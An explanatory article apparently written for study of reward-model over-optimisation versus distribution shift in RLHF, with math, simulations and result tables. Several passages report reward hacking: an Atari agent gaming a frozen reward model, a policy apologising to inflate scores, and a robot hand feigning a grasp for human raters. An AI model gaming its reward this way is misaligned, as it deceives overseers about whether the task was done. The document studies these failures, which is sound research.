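# Whether over-optimising a proxy causes distribution-shift errors, and how the two can be told apart

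## What is over-optimising a proxy, and what is distribution shift?

A system over-optimises a proxy when it keeps getting better at a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, while the thing they want stops improving or gets worse. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it later receives. Machine-learning researchers use both ideas to explain why a system scores well but behaves badly, and it is often unclear which explanation a given result supports.

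An experiment on Atari games shows the difficulty. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents' rewards came from a reward model, a neural network that learned from comparisons between pairs of clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, the annotator making these comparisons was a program with access to the true score, and it made up to 6,800 per run. While an agent trained, the annotator kept comparing new clips of its play, and the reward model kept updating.

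The researchers then took the reward model from the best of these runs, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In none of the nine games did the new agent do significantly better, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. As it trained, the score that the reward model predicted climbed and the real game score collapsed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reprinted one of these plots as their example of an agent gaming its reward model. (The published curves show a single run per game, so they illustrate the failure better than they measure its frequency.)

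One explanation is that the agent's training exploited flaws in the reward model. Training an agent is a search for behaviour that scores well, so it will also turn up behaviour that scores better than it should. Ibarz and colleagues identify one such flaw. Their reward models generally tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps of play but less closely over 25, which left room to exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. The other explanation is that the reward model failed as any model may fail on unfamiliar inputs. The frozen model had learned from clips of an earlier agent's play, and the new agent may have reached parts of the game that those clips covered badly.

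If live feedback stops an agent from exploiting its reward model, that does not show whether the cause was over-optimisation or distribution shift. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. Live feedback trains the reward model on the agent's current behaviour, but it also gives each exploit a low rating soon after it appears. Leike and colleagues treat distribution shift and the exploiting of loopholes as separate problems, and they list live feedback as a remedy for both.

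### Proxies, policies and the sign of over-optimisation

The true objective is what the designers want, and measuring it is often slow or expensive. OpenAI's examples are the helpfulness of a response and the factual accuracy of a claim, which people must check carefully. A proxy is the measurable quantity that developers optimise instead, and a scorer is any function that assigns the proxy score. In the Atari experiment, the game score represented the true objective and the frozen reward model was the scorer. The policy is the system being optimised, described as a probability distribution over outputs for each input, such as joystick moves given a screen or replies given a prompt.

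Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains in its score stop improving the true objective or start to harm it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. The law covers several distinct effects, which the next section discusses separately. One can detect over-optimisation by comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) from the same run. If the later one has a higher proxy score but a lower true score, the optimisation between them did harm.

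A gap between the two scores is weaker evidence than a fall in the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models trained for legal reasoning, the proxy averaged 1.02 over the second half of training while the true reward averaged 0.03. Answers had grown by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit. The true reward did not match the proxy's gains, which is enough to meet the definition of over-optimisation, but these figures do not establish that the true reward fell.

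Over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, distinguishes the two by what is measured. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, on the same metric. An over-optimised policy has really improved at the proxy, and its high scores can carry over to prompts it never trained on, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Lambert counts overfitting in the reward model among the possible causes of over-optimisation, since a reward model that overfits its comparisons will contain errors for a policy to exploit later.

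### How developers train a reward model and optimise against it

Much of the evidence about language models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in three steps in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still describes reward models trained on such comparisons as the standard proxy.

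The middle step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into probabilities of preference. If the reward model gives answer A the score R(A) and answer B the score R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Each comparison carries little information, though. Ibarz and colleagues observe that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, so the model has to infer the size of a difference from other pairs.

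A proxy can also reward the wrong feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that began giving high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then kept apologising, its rewards inflated, and the training run collapsed.

Developers have two common ways to optimise against a finished reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Researchers like best-of-n because n alone sets the strength of the optimisation.

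They use KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved the output distribution. For an output from the optimised policy, the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the starting policy shows how many times likelier it has become. KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, averaged over many such outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. An optimiser that kept only a favoured 1% of the original outputs, in their original proportions, would move the policy by 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100.

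For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If all possible outputs are ranked from 0 (worst proxy score) to 1 (best), a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, and the best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between the two is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarisation, typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

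The formula is exact only when no output repeats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close for long text answers, because the model is unlikely to produce the same one twice.

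Equal KL values also don't mean equal amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. They advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods.

OpenAI treats KL divergence as the amount of optimisation applied, while Ackermann and colleagues describe a KL penalty, subtracted from the reward during training, as a way to keep the policy close to the data the reward model learned from. Both readings are legitimate, so when the reward model's error grows with KL, optimisation and distance from the training data explain the growth equally well.

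### External and induced shift

Researchers classify distribution shift by what changes and by what causes the change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of change: covariate shift, in which the inputs change, and concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A reward model undergoes covariate shift when the answers it scores become longer, and concept shift when people who used to like long answers stop liking them.

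The cause of the shift matters more here. External shift has causes unrelated to the optimiser, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data encounters snowy roads, an example from Krueger and colleagues. The optimiser itself causes induced shift. In their main example, a news recommender that promotes inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, leaving an audience whose clicks are easier to predict. The recommender's accuracy then rises because its inputs have changed.

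Real systems mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a weighted sum,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t,

where D(θ) is the distribution that the deployed model θ brings about and P_t is the part that drifts independently of it. With α_t at 0 the data depend only on the deployed model, and with α_t at 1 the model has no influence on them. Lee and Zrnic argue that deployed systems seldom sit at either end.

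In RLHF, external shift is roughly a change in the prompts and induced shift a change in the responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, measure how poorly the reward model's training data cover the data it later scores, and bound that quantity by the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. The prompt factor depends on whether users ask the kinds of question that annotators saw, and the policy factor depends on how far training has moved the responses.

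LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed the two separately. They tested a reward model for summaries on English text and then on machine translations into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy in picking the preferred summary |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
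| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Unfamiliar responses harmed the scorer's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. But a translation program produced those responses, and no optimiser selected them for their scores, so both shifts had an external cause. The experiment measures how much unfamiliar text harms a scorer's performance, but it doesn't test the scorer on text selected for its high scores.

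Much of the disagreement over the two explanations comes from using one term for both kinds of shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that reward hacking "can be viewed as distribution shift", because optimisation pushes the reward model into regions where it has few labels. The optimisation itself induces this kind of shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that the field defines the term inconsistently. They reserve it for changes in the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the rules of the environment or what the agent observes, and exclude ordinary updates to the policy. The Atari agent began to play differently from its predecessor while the games stayed the same, which is a distribution shift under the first definition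 but not the second. Two people could therefore agree on the facts of the experiment but disagree about whether distribution shift caused the failure.

A distribution shift does not always cause an error. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps against a judge designed to report well-calibrated probabilities, and recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers was correct. The policy's answers changed during training, and none of them were in the data used to calibrate the reward. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the shift did not make the reward overestimate accuracy on average.

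Like the scorer, the policy can encounter unfamiliar data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes errors of the reward model from cases where the policy goes wrong in a new setting even though every reward it received in training was correct. In those cases, the policy had no scoring errors to exploit during training.

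### Why the diagnosis matters

If the problem is that the reward model wasn't trained on outputs like the current ones, the natural remedy is more varied training data. Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, but Casper and colleagues note that collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now produces.

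Wider coverage does not fix flawed judgements. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object while watching two-dimensional images of it. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, which they could not tell from a grasp. More labels from the same viewers, on any distribution of hand movements, would repeat the mistake. Fixing it requires a better scorer, which here means a better view of the scene. In other cases, a better scorer may only require more comparisons of the same kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) stresses that a reward model's accuracy depends on how many comparisons it learned from.

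Developers can also optimise less, by stopping earlier, raising the KL penalty or choosing a smaller n. This takes little effort and requires no knowledge of where the scorer's errors lie. But it gives up any true improvement from further optimisation, and it offers little protection against external shift. For example, if a crash predictor's training data contains no snow, training it for half as long doesn't fill that gap.

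Some remedies help with either problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Other remedies are more specific. Leike and colleagues propose uncertainty estimates, which flag inputs unfamiliar to the reward model, only for distribution shift, and adversarial training, which deliberately searches for loopholes, only for reward hacking. A team that misdiagnoses its failure can spend its labelling budget on covering more kinds of input when the annotators were wrong, or stop training early when its users had changed.

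## Can either error occur without the other?

Each error can occur without the other. Random noise in the scores is enough to make a scorer overrate the outputs an optimiser picks, even if the starting policy already produces outputs of that kind. A scorer can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs when nobody has optimised against it. Real failures often mix the two errors, which makes the pure cases useful as reference points.

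### Regressional and extremal effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the effects of Goodhart's law by mechanism. In a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Outputs with very high scores then tend to be both good and lucky, so selecting for the score also selects partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It can occur even when choosing only among familiar outputs.

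In an extremal effect, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant liken this to out-of-sample prediction, which means applying a statistical model to data outside the range of its training data. Sometimes the learned relationship was too simple, as when a straight line fits a gentle curve over a short range but misses it further out. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings stop tracking storm damage. Height helps basketball players, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk.

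A causal effect arises when someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as a teacher does by changing students' grades. An adversarial effect arises when other people respond to the proxy for their own ends, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

In this taxonomy, an extremal effect is a distribution-shift error caused by the optimiser, so some over-optimisation errors are also distribution-shift errors. Whether all of them are depends on the regressional effect.

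### Noise alone can mislead an optimiser

Suppose that an output's true value and the scorer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy score is their sum. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected proxy score of 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so the expected true value and the expected error are each half of that, or 1.77.

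The scorer has overrated the output it scored highest by a factor of two, although its errors averaged zero over all outputs. But the true value has still risen, and it keeps rising with more draws, so this is selection error without over-optimisation. Best-of-1,000, for example, gives a proxy score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, the real share of the gain is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the proxy. If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the gain would be real.

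Noise on this scale is realistic. The scorer in the example would pick the better of two random outputs 75% of the time, close to the 72.3% that LeVine and colleagues measured for a reward model on familiar English summaries.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If three options have equal value and each is estimated with a standard error of 1, the one that looks best will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart, and 0.21 if they are two units apart, because the option that looks best then usually is the best. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), as a simulation error in the original paper had put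 the last two at 0.22 and 0.05.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards its prior expectation, and shrinks noisier estimates more. In the best-of-100 example, this means halving every score. Halving corrects the forecast for the chosen output to 1.77 but doesn't change the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. Shrinkage can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others.

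Best-of-100 has also moved the output distribution, by about 3.6 nats of KL divergence. To test whether this shift caused the error, one can repeat the selection using a feature unrelated to both value and error, such as a random number attached to each output. The distribution moves just as far, because the KL formula depends only on the number of samples.

| Choice among 100 outputs | KL divergence | Proxy score | True value | Error |
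|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | 3.6 nats | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Highest on an unrelated feature | 3.6 nats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest true value | 3.6 nats | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

All three policies are equally far from the start, but only one has a scoring error. The added error depends on how the selection covaries with the scorer's mistakes, not on distance alone.

To find out why a scorer's error grows with KL, an experiment therefore needs a control policy that has moved equally far without selection for the proxy score. If the error grows on the control's outputs too, unfamiliar outputs are a plausible cause. If it grows only on the proxy-selected outputs, selection is the better explanation. Matching on KL isn't a perfect control, because KL measures how far the distribution has moved but not in which direction. If each possible answer is assigned a fixed random number, picking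 the longest of 100 answers moves the distribution as far as picking the one with the highest number, but the scorer may judge long answers less accurately.

Some real scorers behave roughly as the noise model predicts. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same base model, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped. They treated one as the true objective and ran best-of-n against the others. When the true objective was the model with unaltered labels, the true score hardly fell as KL grew, which fits independent noise. When it was a model with 15% of its labels flipped, the true score declined under nearly all the proxies. Independent normal noise can't produce a decline, so something else must have contributed.

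### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

In the example, optimisation keeps increasing true value because normal distributions have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose an output gets an extremely high score. If errors are normal, the most likely explanation is a fairly large error combined with a fairly high true value. If errors have heavy tails and true values don't, the most likely explanation is a single huge error, and the score is almost no evidence of the output's true value.

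Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both results for independent errors. They selected outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without bound. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value returns to its average without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is no worse than not optimising.

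A proxy that seems excellent on average can still be dangerous to optimise if its errors are heavy-tailed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed errors that follow a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. They estimate that when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

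Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the corresponding results for best-of-n when the true reward has a maximum. Under independent normal errors, the true reward climbs towards that maximum as n grows. Under Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the maximum but above the average. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average. The true reward can fall only if outputs near the top of the proxy ranking are worse than those slightly lower down, and the fall appears only once n is large enough to reach them. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the heaviest tails produced declines at every level of correlation tested. Under one milder heavy-tailed distribution, the true reward kept rising up to n = 512 even though in theory it must eventually fall, so a rising curve over this range doesn't rule out a later decline.

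Heavy tails also allow a large average error at a very small KL divergence. Suppose the error on the starting policy's outputs exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², so that one output in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy, raises the average error by about 20 at a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A KL penalty can't exclude such a policy. A small KL divergence also doesn't mean that every output is familiar, since the starting policy would almost never produce the outputs responsible for the error here.

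Best-of-n can't produce such a policy, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a class of rewards including some heavy-tailed ones, the expected proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. A huge error at a tiny KL is therefore more of a danger in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

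### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed for the Pythia-based model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also approximately normal.

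Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by over 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could gain far more reward for the same KL divergence by ordinary selection. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

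The evidence is also indirect, because Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores, while the theorems concern the tail of the errors. They argue that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt, and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. But it defines a heavy tail differently, as a crowding of scores near the top of a bounded scale, so its results don't directly test the theorems.

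Gui and colleagues had correctness labels, so they could examine the errors directly. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved writing Python programs. In three of them, accuracy fell from the first extra draw onwards, by 8 to 17 percentage points in total. One of these three used a 7B Starling model, apparently from the family whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normally distributed.

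The spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of where limiting n would help. Its result was 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.983 for a statistic based on the correctness of the top-ranked answers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy. At least on these tasks, the spread of the top scores alone therefore seems to be weak evidence about whether a reward model is safe to optimise.

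### Errors that depend on the true value

The assumption of independent error poorly describes how many proxies fail. A proxy usually works in the setting where people adopted it and behaves differently elsewhere. Smiling faces indicate happy people in everyday life, but they would not in a world full of smiling mannequins. An expert's approval is good evidence that a research plan is sound, unless the plan's author has filled it with skilful manipulation. Unlike random noise, such errors depend on the kind of output being scored. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably violate the independence assumption, and that some intuitive ways of relaxing it make their reassuring result false.

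Some forms of dependence between the goal and the error are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model the two as correlated normal variables. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy still raises the goal without limit. They call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even as the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero. A correlation near zero among those options therefore does not prove that optimisation has stopped working.

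Other forms of error do more damage than independent noise can. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when the goal is small. Selecting for an extreme proxy score then drives the goal towards its minimum, whereas independent error would only return it to its average. In this example, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter.

Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n choose worse outputs as the number of draws grows, if the spread of the errors varies between outputs. Gui and colleagues simulated a scorer whose noise was widest for the worst outputs. With enough draws, the top score almost always goes to a bad output with a large positive error, because good outputs have too little noise to score as high. In four of six settings, the quality of best-of-n's picks declined within 512 draws, and in the worst setting it ended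 below that of random choice. In one of the four, the scorer still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

These examples have features of both regressional and extremal effects. The policy never changes, and each output's score is still its true value plus noise, yet the relationship between proxy and goal reverses among the highest-scoring outputs. The theorems about independent error show that selection error can occur without unfamiliar inputs, but they provide much less information about how often real failures are of that kind.

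### Scorers that fail with nothing optimised against them

The reverse case, a distribution-shift error without over-optimisation, is easier to demonstrate. The reward model in LeVine and colleagues' translation test lost accuracy without any optimiser. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 15% to 20% with translated responses but fell to 11% with translated prompts.

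The researchers then replaced, deleted or inserted random words to produce shifts of different sizes. When they altered a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they altered most of the words, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. A scorer's confidence may therefore reveal a small shift less clearly than a large one. The test used one fairly small reward model on one summarisation dataset, and random word changes are not a realistic shift in inputs.

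Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested newer models on a wider range of changes. They took prompts and pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and applied 28 transformations that should leave the better answer better. Some imitate everyday variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program. Nobody tuned the transformations to any particular model. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the usual way lost accuracy in every category:

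| Category | Original accuracy | After all transformations | Points lost to paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Chance is 50%, so the model had little ability to distinguish good answers from bad on difficult chat questions when the inputs were transformed. Paraphrasing did less harm than the full set of transformations in every category except safety, and it is the better guide to the harm ordinary users might cause.

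In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a leading model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so the model had apparently been relying partly on the format. This may not be a case of pure distribution shift, however. Developers compare reward models by their RewardBench scores, and Wu and colleagues suspect that overfitting to the benchmark inflated the original accuracy, which may explain part of the fall.

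Other recent results are harder to attribute to distribution shift. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one type of reward model loses up to 7% of its accuracy on answers written by a different language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that reward models score about 20 points lower on their new test, which uses fresh human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. But the new test was also meant to be harder, so the drop reflects both new inputs and greater difficulty. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote prompts that each make one of four differently styled responses the right choice. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time. This shows that reward models handle varied preferences poorly, but it doesn't measure a loss of accuracy because there was no matching test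 on familiar preferences.

A scorer's loss of accuracy under external shift does not settle what will happen when someone optimises against it. Gui and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. The answers stayed the same throughout, and only the form in which the reward models received the question changed:

| Reward model | Input | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 256 |
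|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Masked question | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Shuffled question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 81.2% | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Shuffled question | 63.9% | 8 | 2.3 points (not significant) |

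Shuffling the question lowered both models' accuracy by at least 12 points but didn't cause a clear decline under best-of-n. Removing the question from Tulu's input lowered accuracy slightly more and did cause a decline. With the question removed, the top 1% of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer, whereas with it shuffled they were still correct more often than average. The missing question may not be the reason, since masking it did little harm and removing it also changed the chat format of Tulu's input. Whatever the reason, an external shift had moved Tulu's errors to the top of its ranking, and selecting among more answers then made the results worse.

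## Is over-optimisation only a distribution shift that the optimiser makes?

Formally, over-optimisation is a distribution shift, because a fixed scorer's average error can grow during optimisation only if the distribution of outputs changes. But unfamiliar outputs may not be the cause, since a policy can also accumulate error by producing more of the familiar outputs that the scorer happens to overrate. Calling over-optimisation a distribution shift can therefore mean either that the outputs changed or that unfamiliar outputs caused the error, and only the second is a claim about causes.

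### The best fit for the starting policy

Ackermann and colleagues argue that distribution shift causes over-optimisation. They start from the fact that human preferences are too complicated for a reward model to reproduce exactly for every possible answer. Training therefore makes the errors small on answers that appear often in the data and leaves larger errors on rare ones.

The comparisons come from the starting policy, so the compromise suits that policy. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, different reward-model parameters would fit human preferences better on the answers it now gives. Let L(θ) be the average loss, on comparisons between the current policy's answers, of a reward model with parameters θ. Let θ° be the parameters that fit the starting policy's answers best, and θ* those that fit the current policy's answers best. By definition,

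L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*),

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. More data doesn't close the gap, because unlimited comparisons from the starting policy only bring training closer to θ°. Statisticians call this covariate shift under a misspecified model, meaning a model that can't represent the truth exactly.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose an answer's true value depends on its level of detail, x, as 2x − x², so that detail helps up to x = 1 and then hurts. In the starting policy's answers, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model can represent only straight lines. A least-squares fit to unlimited data gives it the score 2x − 1. An optimiser then raises the mean of x and leaves the spread alone:

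| Mean of x | Average proxy score | Average true value | Slope of the best line for these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |

The proxy score climbs steadily while the true value rises, peaks and then collapses. If the developers refitted the reward model when the mean reached 1, the best-fitting line would be flat, so further optimisation would not raise the proxy score.

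The shift alone doesn't produce this failure. A reward model that could represent curves would recover 2x − x² exactly from the same data, and would stay accurate however far the policy moved. Ackermann and colleagues' argument therefore needs a limited reward model as well as a moving policy. (With finite data, a flexible reward model can also go wrong where the starting policy supplied few examples.)

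### Does correcting for the shift help?

The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose, importance weighting, counts each old comparison in proportion to how much likelier it has become. For a comparison between answers A and B to the same prompt, the weight is

[π_new(A) × π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)],

where π_old and π_new give each answer's probability under the starting policy and the current one. The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers A both cancel, because neither has changed. With enough data, a reward model trained on the weighted comparisons converges to θ*, and nobody has to label anything new. In the example above, the weights would favour answers near the new mean and so produce the flat line. They wouldn't correct the annotators' own mistakes, because the method takes the recorded preferences as given.

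Long answers make the weights hard to use. The probability of a long answer is a product over many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), so the ratios can be enormous, and the guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion to the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratios at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. A comparison's weight could then rise by at most about 0.2%, and would fall by about 1.4% if its answers had become a million times less likely.

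The experiments used a gold reward model, a large scorer that stands in for human judgement. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers for training and later judged the finished policies. The researchers refitted the smaller, proxy reward model after every 100,000 training samples. From then on, the KL penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. The table gives the share of cases in which the gold reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer:

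| Task and language model | Starting policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

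The method gained between 9 and 28 points in summarisation and about 3 points in chat. The first row averages three runs and the others show one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

These gains don't establish that correcting the shift was what helped, because the method changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues separated some of them in single runs with Pythia 1B:

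| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Same, with optimiser and value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| Same, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model produced about two thirds of the total gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.7 to 2.9 points in the main comparison. A weaker KL penalty also improved standard training, but not to the level of the full method.

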